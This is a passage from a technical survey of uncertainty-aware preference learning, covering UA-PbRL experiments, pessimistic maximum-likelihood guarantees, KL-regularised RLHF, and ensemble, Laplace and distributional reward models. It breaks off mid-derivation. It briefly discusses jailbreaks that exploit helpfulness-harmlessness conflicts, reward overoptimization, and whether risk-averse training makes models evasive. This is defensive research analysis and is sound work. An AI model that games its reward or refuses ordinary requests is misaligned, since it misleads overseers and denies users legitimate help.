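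Choosing the action with the best CVaR at each step does not, in general, give the best CVaR for the whole episode. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) cites a 2022 result by Lim and Malik that a common family of such methods optimises neither whole-episode risk nor *nested* risk, which applies the risk measure again at every step. Xu and colleagues use Lim and Malik's remedy, a threshold that moves with the rewards collected so far:

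next threshold = (current threshold − reward received) / discount factor.

The policy picks the action whose total future reward falls short of the threshold by the least on average. Suppose the threshold starts at 10, there is no discounting, and the first step earns 4, so the next threshold is 6. A certain reward of 5 falls short by 1, while a coin flip between 0 and 12 falls short by 3 on average, so the policy takes the 5 even though the coin flip has the higher mean. If the first step had earned 12, the threshold would be −2 and neither option would fall short.

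Xu and colleagues prove that the reward update converges and rely on earlier work for the policy. They give no guarantee on how good the final policy is after a given number of comparisons. *RA-PbRL* (2024), another preference-based method that uses CVaR, has efficiency guarantees for both whole-episode and nested risk.

The critic also treats uncertainty about a reward as independent noise at each step, but errors caused by missing data are correlated across steps. If a model overrates one square of a noisy region because nobody has judged routes through it, it probably overrates the neighbouring squares too, so the errors add up along the route instead of cancelling.

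In the first Gridworld, the learned rewards were about −0.052 per step on the safe route, with a standard deviation of 0.002, and about 0 per step in the risky region, with a standard deviation of about 0.08. Over twelve steps, ignoring discounting, the safe route has a CVaR of about −0.64. The risky route's is about −0.49 if the errors are independent, and about −1.7 if all its steps share the same error. So if the errors are independent, uncertainty in the rewards alone would not make the policy take the safe route. Xu and colleagues report that the policy did take it, and by this rough calculation the noise in the agent's movement, or the penalty on rare actions, must have helped.

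### Scarce comparisons or noisy movement?

In all three Gridworlds, the learned rewards were higher on average and much more variable in the risky region. The higher average follows from the labels, because the script labeled the risky trajectory as preferred with probability 0.6. When Xu and colleagues raised this probability to 0.7 and 0.8, the gap in average reward between the two regions grew, but the gap in variance stayed about the same. They conclude that the variance comes mainly from the dataset.

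This is fair evidence that randomness in the labels is not the source, because a label with an 80% chance is more predictable than one with a 60% chance. It does not separate the two remaining explanations, because noisy movement in the risky region is also why that region has few comparisons per segment, and the noise was the same at all three strengths. Separating them would require a noisy region with many comparisons and a quiet region with very few.

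The explanation of the uncertainty changed between two versions of this work. A 2024 workshop version, *Uncertainty-aware Preference Alignment in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Xu, Yue and colleagues), attributes it to the diverse backgrounds of the people giving the judgements. This is aleatoric uncertainty, because collecting more answers would not make these people agree. The 2025 paper attributes it to a lack of comparisons, which is epistemic. Both versions rely mainly on a MAP reward with an informative prior, a distribution over rewards, and CVaR.

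*Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) notes that the two kinds of uncertainty are usually hard to distinguish, and argues that a high level of either makes a reward prediction unreliable. Knowing that at least one is high may be enough for a policy that only has to avoid bad outcomes. But someone deciding whether to pay for more comparisons needs to know which one is high, because more comparisons would make the rewards more certain without reducing the noise in the agent's movements.

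Ma and colleagues' experiments show that a policy can learn to avoid risky regions even when there is no uncertainty about preferences. Their agents received ordinary rewards, and crossing a marked region occasionally triggered a large penalty. In a simple navigation task, the version of CODAC trained on CVaR spent no time in the region over 100 test episodes, while the version trained on average return spent about 108 time steps there. With a four-legged "Ant" robot, the totals were about 348 and 936. The training data came entirely from an agent that ignored risk. So when UA-PbRL avoids a noisy region, the critic and CVaR may be partly responsible, since they would respond to the noise even without uncertainty about preferences.

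### Labels that favour the risky route

PointMaze uses continuous versions of the same three maps. The agent steers a ball, and random noise disturbs the ball's movement in the risky regions. Each policy supplied only 30 trajectories, and the script labelled 2,000 comparisons of 100-step segments. Xu and colleagues count a *violation* for every time step in a risky region, and average each result over four training runs.

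Standard preference-based learning, with a maximum-likelihood reward and a conservative critic, averaged 273, 121 and 71 violations per episode in the three mazes. UA-PbRL averaged 86, 5 and 28. The competing method with the fewest violations, an ensemble of maximum-likelihood reward models with a risk-averse policy, averaged 172, 98 and 54. UA-PbRL is clearly better than this ensemble only in the second maze. In the first, UA-PbRL's standard deviation was as large as its average (86.1 ± 86.4), and in the third the two methods' results overlap heavily.

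UA-PbRL had the best average reward only in the third maze. In the first, it scored 32.6, while contrastive preference learning (CPL), which trains a policy without a reward model, scored 47.6. UA-PbRL had the best average reward over the worst 10% of episodes in all three mazes, but in each maze its lead was smaller than the variation between runs.

Xu and colleagues deliberately scripted the preference labels to favour the risky routes that UA-PbRL avoids, to test whether the method would still avoid them. In PointMaze, as in the Gridworlds, the risky trajectory was labelled as preferred with probability 0.6. In the two robot tasks below, the preferred segment was the one with the higher reward if the rewards differed by more than 10, and otherwise the one with more time in the risky region.

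The experiments are a demanding test of caution, but they are an odd way to test whether an agent learns what people want, because an agent that faithfully followed these labels would often take the risky route and be counted as failing. The results are good news only if the people behind the labels also cared about avoiding the risky region, in a way their answers didn't show. The behaviour that was rare in the data was also dangerous, by design or by assumption. The same caution would presumably apply to a rare behaviour that was safe and better, where it would be a mistake.

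### What the ablations separate

In the larger robot tasks, a simulated Ant and a three-segment "Swimmer" travel to a target, and a risky region lies in the middle of the direct route. The reward at each step is the negative distance to the target plus a small bonus for speed, so totals closer to zero are better. For each robot, Xu and colleagues trained one agent for average reward and one for CVaR, took 100 trajectories from each, and had the script label 5,000 comparisons. Half of the trajectories therefore came from an agent trained to avoid risk, which makes the task easier than Ma and colleagues' version.

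In the table, "standard" is the maximum-likelihood method, and "standard + CODAC" replaces its critic with a distributional one. "Ensemble + CVaR" is the risk-averse ensemble from PointMaze. "Fixed prior" is UA-PbRL with a Beta(1, 1) prior for every trajectory, and "risk-neutral" is UA-PbRL trained on average reward instead of CVaR.

| Method | Ant: mean reward | Ant: worst 10% | Ant: violations | Swimmer: mean reward | Swimmer: worst 10% | Swimmer: violations |
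|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL | −1,819 | −2,804 | 46.1 | −2,498 | −3,981 | 293.8 |
| Standard | −1,815 | −3,092 | 58.4 | −2,822 | −4,513 | 332.9 |
| Standard + CODAC | −1,583 | −2,922 | 68.5 | −2,698 | −4,316 | 316.7 |
| Ensemble + CVaR | −1,677 | −2,592 | 51.2 | −2,791 | −3,792 | 220.1 |
| UA-PbRL, fixed prior | −2,061 | −2,577 | 44.4 | −2,711 | −3,856 | 252.4 |
| UA-PbRL, risk-neutral | −1,768 | −2,635 | 53.2 | −2,575 | −4,070 | 230.8 |
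| UA-PbRL | −1,896 | −2,215 | 21.8 | −2,913 | −3,498 | 113.6 |

UA-PbRL has the fewest violations and the best worst-case reward on both robots, but it gives up average reward to achieve this. In Swimmer its mean is the lowest of the seven methods, about 17% worse than CPL's, and in Ant only the fixed-prior version does worse. The Swimmer results vary by roughly 200 to 300 between runs, so the gap between UA-PbRL and the standard method could be due to chance, but the gap to CPL is less likely to be.

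Removing either the learned prior or the risk-averse policy loses most of the benefit. In Ant, replacing the learned prior with Beta(1, 1) raises violations from 21.8 to 44.4, and training on average reward raises them to 53.2, close to the standard method's 58.4. Swimmer shows the same pattern. This fits the earlier argument that the learned prior does little to restrain rare trajectories by itself, and it seems to help mainly when a later stage responds to the spread of the rewards.

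The fixed-prior version still uses a proper prior on reward, Beta(1, 1), which keeps every estimate finite, so it does not show what happens without a prior. The ensemble with CVaR comes closest to having no prior, since its reward models use maximum likelihood. It had somewhat more violations than the fixed-prior version in Ant (51.2 against 44.4) and fewer in Swimmer (220.1 against 252.4). A fixed prior therefore does not clearly beat an ensemble here, although the two methods also represent uncertainty differently. A direct test would keep UA-PbRL's reward distribution, critic and policy, and set α and β to zero.

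The ablations also don't show why the learned prior helps. It might reflect how little data there is about the risky region. It might instead change the average rewards by counting the comparisons twice, or improve them by sharing information between similar segments. Setting α and β from other segments' comparisons, as suggested above, would help separate these explanations.

Xu and colleagues also varied the risk level in Ant. Training on the worst 5% of outcomes instead of the worst 10% reduced violations slightly, from 21.8 to 19.1, but worsened both the average reward (−2,084) and the worst-case reward (−2,420). Training on the worst 20% raised violations to 30.1. More caution can therefore lower even the worst-case reward, perhaps because a smaller tail has fewer samples to estimate it from.

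### Human labels and penalties the labellers never saw

Xu and colleagues also tested UA-PbRL with real human preferences on four datasets from D4RL, a standard collection for offline learning. The datasets record the behaviour of two simulated robots, a two-legged Walker and a running HalfCheetah. The "medium-replay" sets contain the experience of a partly trained agent, and the "medium-expert" sets mix expert and weaker behaviour.

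The original tasks have no randomness, so the experiments add random penalties. At each step where the HalfCheetah exceeds a speed limit, it loses 70 points with probability 0.1. At each step where the Walker leans too far, it loses 30 points with the same probability. A step over the limit counts as a violation.

| Dataset | Standard: reward / violations | Ensemble + CVaR: reward / violations | UA-PbRL: reward / violations |
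|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium-replay | 449 / 46.3 | 518 / 10.7 | 679 / 0.0 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 426 / 55.5 | 919 / 12.4 | 1,153 / 13.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 31 / 83.4 | 260 / 44.1 | 384 / 17.1 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 553 / 105.5 | 536 / 62.0 | 551 / 49.0 |

These results are stronger than those with scripted labels. UA-PbRL has the highest average reward on three datasets and is within 2 points of the best on the fourth. Caution lowers the reward less here because every violation carries an expected penalty, 7 points for the HalfCheetah and 3 for the Walker. On the HalfCheetah's medium-replay data, UA-PbRL has about 66 fewer violations per episode than the standard method, which avoids about 464 points in expected penalties. Its total lead is only 353 points, so before penalties it earned slightly less than the standard method.

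The human labels came from a public collection made for the original tasks, so they could not reflect the added penalties. Xu and colleagues argue that the method succeeds because the dangerous behaviours, high speeds and steep angles, are rare in the data, so their rewards are uncertain and the risk-averse policy avoids them. This is plausible, but it means the method's success depends on the penalties falling on rare behaviour. Putting the same penalties on a common speed or posture would test the explanation.

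### Harmful answers as rare answers

The same idea motivates the language-model test. Xu and colleagues argue that harmful sentences are rare in typical training data, so their rewards should be uncertain and a risk-averse policy should produce fewer of them. They fine-tuned TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3-8B on 10,000 human comparisons from a safety dataset, giving priority to the safer response. For 280 prompts from 14 categories of harm, GPT-4o then compared each model's answers from before and after fine-tuning.

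The test also included distributional preference learning (DPL), which models a spread of rewards that arises when people judge by different hidden criteria. Here it too used a risk-averse policy. The win rates over the original models were:

| Method | Llama-3-8B | TinyLlama-1.1B |
|---|---|---|
| UA-PbRL | 65.7% | 61.1% |
| DPL | 62.9% | 60.7% |
| Standard RLHF | 59.3% | 53.2% |

With 280 prompts, the difference between two such win rates has a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points if the results are independent. UA-PbRL's leads over DPL, 0.4 points on TinyLlama (one prompt) and 2.8 points on Llama-3 (eight prompts), could easily be due to chance. Its leads over standard RLHF, 7.9 and 6.4 points, are each just inside the margin. Averaged over the two models, the lead over RLHF is about 7 points with a margin of about 6, so a real advantage is likely. All the methods answered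 the same prompts, so comparing them prompt by prompt might give a clearer result.

UA-PbRL's advantage over RLHF is, by itself, little evidence that the Beta prior helps, since DPL does about as well without one. Both UA-PbRL and DPL use a distribution over rewards and a risk-averse policy, and either could account for the gain.

The test also covers only harmful prompts, where a vague or evasive reply can win. In the example Xu and colleagues print, a user asks how to falsify passports and driver's licences. The RLHF model suggests methods, while the UA-PbRL model declines but recommends asking on Quora or Reddit. The win rates don't show whether the caution made either model less useful on ordinary requests.

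Harmful responses were rare partly because the researchers chose the 10,000 comparisons to contain more safe responses than harmful ones. If refusals had been rare instead, then by the same reasoning, we would expect their rewards to be uncertain and a risk-averse policy to avoid refusing.

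## Pessimistic maximum likelihood: choosing the policy with the best guaranteed value

Zhu and colleagues prove a performance guarantee for pessimistic maximum likelihood. UA-PbRL has no such guarantee, but their proof covers a much simpler kind of reward. The method collects every reward function reasonably consistent with the comparisons, scores each policy by its lowest value under any of them, and picks the policy with the highest score.

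### An ellipsoid of plausible rewards

The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of d features,

r(x, y) = θ · z(x, y),

where the vector z describes response y to prompt x, and θ holds the weights. In a language model, z could be the numbers that feed the network's last layer. Zhu and colleagues treat z as fixed and known, so the comparisons only have to determine θ. The policy gives one response to each prompt and maximises reward alone, with no KL penalty.

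A comparison depends on θ only through u, the difference between the two responses' features. The average of uuᵀ over all n comparisons is a d × d covariance matrix, Σ, which records how thoroughly the comparisons have explored each direction. If e is the error in the estimated weights, eᵀΣe is the average squared error in the predicted reward gaps of the pairs that people compared. With probability at least 1 − δ, the MLE θ̂ satisfies

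√(eᵀΣe) ≤ R, with R = (C/γ) · √((d + log(1/δ)) / n),

where C is a universal constant and γ is the smallest value that p(1 − p) can take for any win probability p.

At the true weights, the slope of the log-likelihood comes only from randomness in people's choices, and its size is about √((d + log(1/δ))/n). The log-likelihood also curves downwards at a rate of at least γ in the directions that Σ records, so a slope of that size can move the peak only a limited distance from the true weights, which gives the bound. Large reward gaps make γ small, because the result of a lopsided comparison is nearly certain in advance and carries little information. If the largest possible gap rises from 1 to 4, γ falls from 0.197 to 0.018, and reaching the same R takes about 120 times as many comparisons.

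The weights that lie within R of θ̂ on this measure form an ellipsoid, narrow in directions with many comparisons and long in directions with few. Let z_π be the average features of the responses that policy π gives. The lowest value of π over the ellipsoid is

θ̂ · (z_π − v) − R · √((z_π − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z_π − v)).

The first term is the policy's estimated reward, measured from a baseline v. The second is the penalty. R sets the general level of doubt, and the square root measures how far the policy departs from the baseline in poorly explored directions. Suppose that only m of the n comparisons vary a certain feature, each by one unit. A policy that departs from the baseline by one unit in that feature has a square root of √(n/m). Since R shrinks as 1/√n, the penalty shrinks as 1/√m, and a million comparisons that vary other features do nothing to reduce it. (If no comparison varies the feature,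 Σ has no inverse. Zhu and colleagues then add a small multiple of the identity matrix to Σ and enlarge R accordingly.)

The baseline is necessary because comparisons determine only differences in reward. In Zhu and colleagues' example, one response has features (1, 1) and the other (1, 0). They share the first feature, so comparing them gives no information about its effect on reward. Without a baseline, both responses would get an unbounded penalty for that feature, even though it has no bearing on which is better. With the baseline v = (1, 0), the shared feature cancels and the first response's penalty is at most R.

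If the true weights lie inside the ellipsoid, the chosen policy's real value is at least its lowest value. That lowest value is at least the lowest value of any other policy π, which is below π's real value by at most twice π's penalty. So the chosen policy's real value is below π's by at most twice π's penalty. This bound is small for a good policy π if the data cover that policy well, a condition called *single-policy coverage*. A greedy policy, which maximises the estimated reward, needs far more coverage, since a large overestimate of any response could mislead it. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the pessimistic rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

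### One unlucky vote

The counterexample has a single prompt and four responses, A to D. People compare A with B n − 1 times and B with C once, and they never see D. The reward depends on two features with true weights −1 and 0.1, so D is best and A and B are much worse.

B is worse than C but wins their one comparison with probability 0.27. When B wins, the likelihood keeps rising as the weight on the first feature increases, so the estimated weight is bounded only by the limit on the length of θ, which holds it to about 1.36. The table shows the result for n = 10,001, with the second weight estimated correctly, R = 3/√n, and v = (0, 0), which makes C the baseline.

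| Response | Features | True reward | Estimated reward | Penalty | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.46 | 3.00 | −1.54 |
| B | (1, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 | 3.00 | −1.64 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The greedy policy picks A and loses 1.0. Its expected loss stays near 0.27 even with more data, because all the extra comparisons are between A and B. This is well above the 0.1 in Zhu and colleagues' theorem. (Their proof covers only n above 500, but the same vote has the same effect in smaller samples.) The pessimistic policy picks D. The evidence that D is better than C comes from the 10,000 comparisons of A and B, because the two members of each pair differ by exactly the second feature.

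With R = 3/√n, the pessimistic policy switches from C to D after about 900 comparisons. Until then it picks C and loses 0.1. The theorem's R is much larger. With δ = 0.05 and the theorem's unspecified constant (also called C) set to 1, the switch would take about 220,000 comparisons. So a practitioner would have to tune R, and the theorem's guarantee would no longer apply.

The success of pessimism also depends on the baseline. Zhu and colleagues' rule of thumb is to use the most common feature vector in the data, which here is B's. A then differs from the baseline only in the well-explored second feature and has a lowest value of 0.07, while C and D each carry a penalty of about 3. The pessimistic policy now picks A and loses 1.0 on every dataset, not just the unlucky 27%, which makes it worse than the greedy policy. This is consistent with the theorem, because the data cover the difference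 between D and C but not the difference between D and B. Pessimism favors options that the data compare well with the baseline, even when the baseline is bad.

Zhu and colleagues simulated this example with n from 10 to 500, running 100 trials at each value. The MLE's error, measured by Σ, shrank as n grew, but the greedy policy did not improve. The pessimistic policy's loss fell towards zero.

The guarantee only partly extends to neural networks. When the reward is not linear in the weights, Zhu and colleagues' error bound includes a term that depends on the reward's curvature and does not vanish, however many comparisons are collected. They note that the algorithm may be impossible to run directly on a neural network, and suggest substitutes such as a penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point.

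### The same ellipsoid as a credible region

A Bayesian can arrive at nearly the same penalty. Give each weight an independent normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1/τ. The posterior has no simple form, so a *Laplace approximation* replaces it with a normal distribution centred on its peak, the MAP estimate, and matches the curvature there. The precision matrix (the inverse of the covariance) is

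P = p₁(1 − p₁)u₁u₁ᵀ + … + pₙ(1 − pₙ)uₙuₙᵀ + τI,

where pᵢ is the predicted win probability in comparison i. The weights that satisfy

(θ − θ_MAP)ᵀ P (θ − θ_MAP) ≤ q

form a *credible region*, which has posterior probability 1 − δ if q is the matching quantile of a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. If every pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) equalled γ, this ellipsoid would have the same shape as Zhu and colleagues', with τ/(nγ) as the multiple of the identity that they add to Σ. The lowest value of a policy over the region is its posterior mean minus √q posterior standard deviations, which is the simple pessimistic rule r̂ − λs with λ = √q.

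The prior and the pessimism still have different effects. In the counterexample, a prior variance of 1 lowers the first weight from 1.36 to 0.40 after the unlucky vote, but A still has the highest estimated reward, at 0.50. A stronger prior of this kind would not change that, because the weight shrinks towards zero but never turns negative. Subtracting 2.45 standard deviations from each estimate, for a 95% region over the two weights that matter, lowers A to −1.70 and D only to 0.05, so D now ranks above A.

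Using a credible region instead changes the meaning of "95%". Under Zhu and colleagues' guarantee, for any fixed true weights within the length limit, at least 95% of datasets give an ellipsoid that contains them. A credible region contains the true weights 95% of the time on average over weights drawn from the prior, but it can miss far more often for particular weights that are unlikely under the prior. With a prior standard deviation of 0.1, the region for the first weight after the unlucky vote runs from about −0.24 to 0.25 and excludes the true value, −1.

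In return, the Bayesian region is usually much smaller. It uses the actual values of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) instead of the worst case, and even in the worst case its width grows with 1/√γ, not 1/γ. The Laplace approximation adds its own error, probably largest for directions with only one or two comparisons, where pessimism matters most.

Whether the greedy policy was a mistake also depends on which of the two readings we use. If the weights came from the prior, A would have the highest expected reward after B's win, and choosing it would be right on average. Choosing D would then give up some average reward to avoid a bad outcome.

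### Whole trajectories, and what the data must cover

For trajectories, Zhu and colleagues add up the features of all the steps and apply the same method, assuming that the agent knows how its actions affect the environment. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, drop the linear reward. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, accepts any class of reward functions on whole trajectories, including neural networks. In place of an ellipsoid, it keeps every function whose log-likelihood is within a fixed margin of the maximum. It then chooses the policy with the highest

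minimum over plausible r: (average reward of π) − (average reward of a reference distribution of trajectories).

The reference distribution does the job of v. If it is the distribution that one side of the comparisons came from, the result is easy to interpret: with high probability, the chosen policy does at least as well as those trajectories did on average. FREEHAND's loss against any target policy is at most of order

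(K/γ) · √(log(size of the reward class) / n).

Here K measures coverage. Each reward function in the class has an average error in the reward gap between the target policy and the reference distribution, and a root-mean-square error over the compared pairs. K is the largest ratio of the first error to the second. K² is at most the largest ratio between a trajectory's probability under the target policy and its probability in the data.

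That worst case can be severe. Suppose the data come from an agent that picks one of two actions at random for 20 steps, and the target policy always takes the first. At each step, the target's action is only twice as common under the target policy as in the data, but the whole trajectory is 2²⁰, or about a million, times as common.

Zhan and colleagues prove that coverage of single steps is not enough in general, even if the reward is a sum over steps. For example, if the data in a two-step problem contain only the trajectories left-left and right-right, each action appears half the time at each step, but no number of comparisons can show whether left-right is better than either.

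Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, show when it is enough. Both trajectories in every comparison must come from the same behaviour policy, which chooses each action from the current state alone. This rules out the left-left and right-right data, because such a policy would sometimes produce left-right too. The reward must be a sum over steps. The class of reward functions must contain the true one, and the class of value functions must be able to represent the result of any one-step update. Their algorithm, OPAC, then loses at most of order

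H² · √(K_step / n),

where H is the number of steps and K_step is the largest per-step ratio. In the 20-step example, K_step is 2, not a million.

The bound also has factors that depend on how informative comparisons remain when total rewards range from 0 to H. Under Bradley–Terry, these factors could be large for long trajectories, for the same reason that γ is small. Ren and Xie prove that the H² factor is unavoidable when the label is a noisy total score, but they give no matching lower bound for comparisons.

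It also matters that a trajectory's reward is a sum over its steps. Ren and Xie show that when a trajectory succeeds only if every step does, as in a mathematical proof, the number of trajectories needed to learn from success labels can grow as 2^H, where H is the number of steps, even with good per-step coverage. For H = 20, guaranteeing an expected loss below 1/8 would take over 260,000 trajectories.

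### Does a KL penalty make pessimism unnecessary?

All these results concern policies that maximise reward alone. Language-model training usually includes a KL penalty, and Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that the plain MLE is then enough. They fit the reward by maximum likelihood and plug it into the exact solution π ∝ π_ref · exp(r̂/β), without subtracting anything for uncertainty. A version of their theorem also covers preferences that no reward function can explain.

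Their argument starts from a limit on how far training can move the policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the trained policy gives every response between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β) times its probability under the reference policy. Data that cover the reference policy therefore cover every policy that training could produce, up to that factor. The penalty also makes the policy shift gradually as reward estimates change, whereas a greedy policy jumps from one response to another when two estimates cross. This gradual shift makes the loss proportional to the square of the reward error. The number of comparisons needed to reach a loss of ε is therefore proportional to 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² in Zhu and colleagues' setting.

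The number of comparisons in the Bradley–Terry version is

(6/β) · e^(2/β + 1) · K_ref · log(size of the reward class / δ) / ε,

where K_ref measures how well the data cover pairs of responses from the reference policy. The first two factors multiply to about 120 at β = 1 and about 79 billion at β = 0.1. Wu and colleagues' simulations do not test this offline result. They are online, with six actions and β = 1, and compare plain estimates with *optimism*, which favours uncertain actions in order to explore them. The two performed similarly, with plain estimates slightly worse over time.

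Zhu and colleagues' counterexample still holds despite the objection, because D never appears in the data and K_ref is infinite. The KL penalty reduces the harm from the unlucky vote but does not eliminate it. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the vote still lowers regularised value by about 0.60, however large n is. At β = 10, the loss is about 0.07.

Work from 2026 has narrowed the disagreement, mostly in settings where the learner sees numerical rewards instead of comparisons. In *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, Ji, Di and colleagues (2026) find that a pessimistic method matches the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, at every strength of regularisation. The amount of data it needs depends on the largest ratio between the optimal policy's probabilities and the reference policy's. If the reference policy gives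 the best response 10% of the time, that ratio is at most 10 for any β, while the factor in Wu and colleagues' bound grows exponentially as β falls.

For tasks with several steps, *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) reaches the 1/ε rate without pessimism, but its bound is again exponential. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, points out that the bound grows as e^(H(H+1)/β), where H is the number of steps.

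These exponential factors might only reflect loose proofs, but Liu also constructs a case in which plain estimates fail. Half the time, the reference policy takes a main action that succeeds with probability 3/4. The other half is spread over so many rare actions that each appears about once in the data, and each succeeds with probability 1/2. A rare action that succeeded on its only try is estimated to succeed every time. When β is below about 1/35 of the largest possible total reward (a limit that falls as the dataset grows), the plain policy puts at least half its probability on such actions. Its expected loss is then at least 9% of that reward, however large the dataset, while the pessimistic policy's loss tends to zero as the dataset grows.

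This is the same problem as the item with a 1–0 record. At β near 1/35 of the maximum, a uniform prior on the success rates would repair most of the damage, because one success in one try would give an estimate of 2/3, below the main action's 3/4. The prior helps in Liu's example but not in Zhu and colleagues', where the misleading vote changes the sign of a weight and shrinkage cannot reverse it.

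Liu leaves open whether pessimism is needed at large β. In one simulation, with β eight times the largest total reward, the plain estimate lost less than either pessimistic version, but Liu cautions that one cannot tell from this family of problems whether pessimism is needed.

On current evidence, plain estimates are a reasonable choice if β is comparable to the range of rewards, the data cover everything the reference policy does, and the regularised value is the real goal. The case for pessimism is stronger if β is small, or if the data cover a good policy but not its alternatives.

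The last of the conditions for plain estimates is easy to overlook. A policy within ε of the best regularised value is guaranteed a true reward within

ε + β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

of any other policy π. Let π always give a response that the reference policy gives 10% of the time, so the KL divergence is 2.3. At β = 1, the guarantee allows a shortfall of more than 2.3 when rewards only run from 0 to 1, so it promises nothing about true reward compared with π. At β = 0.1 the shortfall is at most 0.23 + ε, which is useful, but there Wu and colleagues' bound asks for tens of billions of comparisons. A developer who uses the KL penalty only as protection against reward errors, and cares about true reward, therefore gets little assurance from the theorem.

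Wu and colleagues' practical argument is harder to answer. Pessimism requires building a confidence set and optimising over it, which plain estimates avoid. Zhan and colleagues concede that FREEHAND's planning step is computationally hard in general, and propose replacing the strict limit on plausible rewards with a penalty on rewards that fit the comparisons badly.

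## Uncertain reward models for language models

Confidence sets take a lot of computation even when the reward is a weighted sum of a few thousand fixed features. For a network with a billion weights, the covariance matrix would have 10¹⁸ entries. Researchers who train language models therefore approximate the posterior. They then reduce each response's distribution of possible rewards to one number, because the usual training objective uses only one reward per response. They cannot penalize uncertainty that the approximation leaves out.

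### Approximating a posterior over rewards

The most common approximation is an ensemble of reward models trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. The variance of their scores estimates epistemic uncertainty. Comparisons don't determine a reward's absolute level, so for any prompt, members' scores can differ by a constant that doesn't affect which response is better. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that this makes the minimum or median across members meaningless, so they add a small penalty on (winner's reward + loser's reward)² to give all the members a common level.

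Ensembles require extra memory and computation, as *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) stresses. To reduce this, some ensembles share one pretrained network and train only several output layers. *Monte Carlo dropout* uses a single trained network. Each time it scores a response, it sets a random selection of internal features to zero, and the variation across repeated scorings serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The size of that variation depends partly on the share of features dropped, which the developer chooses.

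A *Laplace approximation*, the normal distribution fitted around a posterior's peak, becomes affordable if it covers only a small part of the network. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each pretrained weight matrix and learns a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) applied the approximation to these adapter weights, about 6 million of them, where an earlier Bayesian method had to handle a billion attention weights. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, brought the technique to reward models:

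1. Train the adapter in the ordinary way.
2. Give its weights a normal prior with variance 1/τ, and compute the covariance Σ = (curvature of the loss + τI)⁻¹ at the trained weights.
3. Treat the reward as linear in the weights near that point. If g is the gradient of a response's reward with respect to the weights, the reward's variance is gᵀΣg.

This calculation is the same as the one for the credible region of a linear reward, except that g replaces the features. A full curvature matrix is too large even for 6 million weights, so *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) describes a version that builds the matrix from products of smaller ones. The variance is epistemic, and it is large when a response depends on weights that the comparisons barely constrain. It covers only uncertainty about the adapter and treats everything in the frozen network as certain.

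A fourth kind of model outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for each response and learns both from the comparisons. If the scores of A and B are independent and normal, A's score is higher with probability

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Here σ describes how much judgements of the same response vary, which is aleatoric uncertainty. More votes would measure σ more precisely without shrinking it.

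### When the spread comes from the raters

Distributional preference learning (DPL), which was compared with UA-PbRL on harmful prompts, belongs to this last kind. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) designed it for *hidden context*, which is anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from mostly well-off students. Most of these students prefer other content to information about a grant for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention the grant less.

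Suppose that, compared with some alternative, the grant information is worth −1 to 80% of students and +10 to the other 20%. Its average value is +1.2, but 80% of votes go against it, so an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit gives it a reward lower than the alternative's by log 4, or about 1.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, if people compare all pairs equally often, the fitted reward ranks responses by their average chance of winning, a voting rule known as the Borda count. The strength of people's preferences is lost, and raters can have an incentive to misreport what they prefer.

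DPL flags responses on which the hidden groups disagree, though it does not recover those strengths. One test used data in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Many *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, work by making these two aims conflict. Penalising the spread greatly reduced how often the preference model favoured the jailbroken response.

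This penalty is useful, but it lowers the reward for controversial responses, and its size for a response unlike anything in the data depends on how the network happens to extrapolate. Handling both disagreement (aleatoric uncertainty) and lack of data (epistemic uncertainty) takes two mechanisms. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) uses a predicted variance for the first and an ensemble for the second. According to *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026), this combination improved both benchmark accuracy and the policies trained on the rewards.

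### From a distribution to one reward

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared three rules for combining an ensemble: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. Yang and colleagues also tried subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation. Hahami and colleagues derived two more rules by asking which single reward r̃ should replace r̂ in the KL-regularised objective when the reward follows a distribution p.

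Their Bayesian rule supposes that a response with reward r "succeeds" with probability exp(r/β), where β is the KL coefficient and rewards are shifted so that none exceeds 0. Averaging over the uncertain reward gives a success probability of E[exp(r/β)]. Conditioning the reference policy on success then gives π ∝ π_ref · E[exp(r/β)]. The usual solution is π ∝ π_ref · exp(r̃/β), and the two agree if

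r̃ = β log E[exp(r/β)].

If p is normal with mean μ and variance σ², completing the square gives

−(r − μ)²/(2σ²) + r/β = −(r − μ − σ²/β)²/(2σ²) + μ/β + σ²/(2β²).

The squared term on the right describes a normal density with a shifted mean, which still integrates to 1. The expectation is therefore exp(μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and

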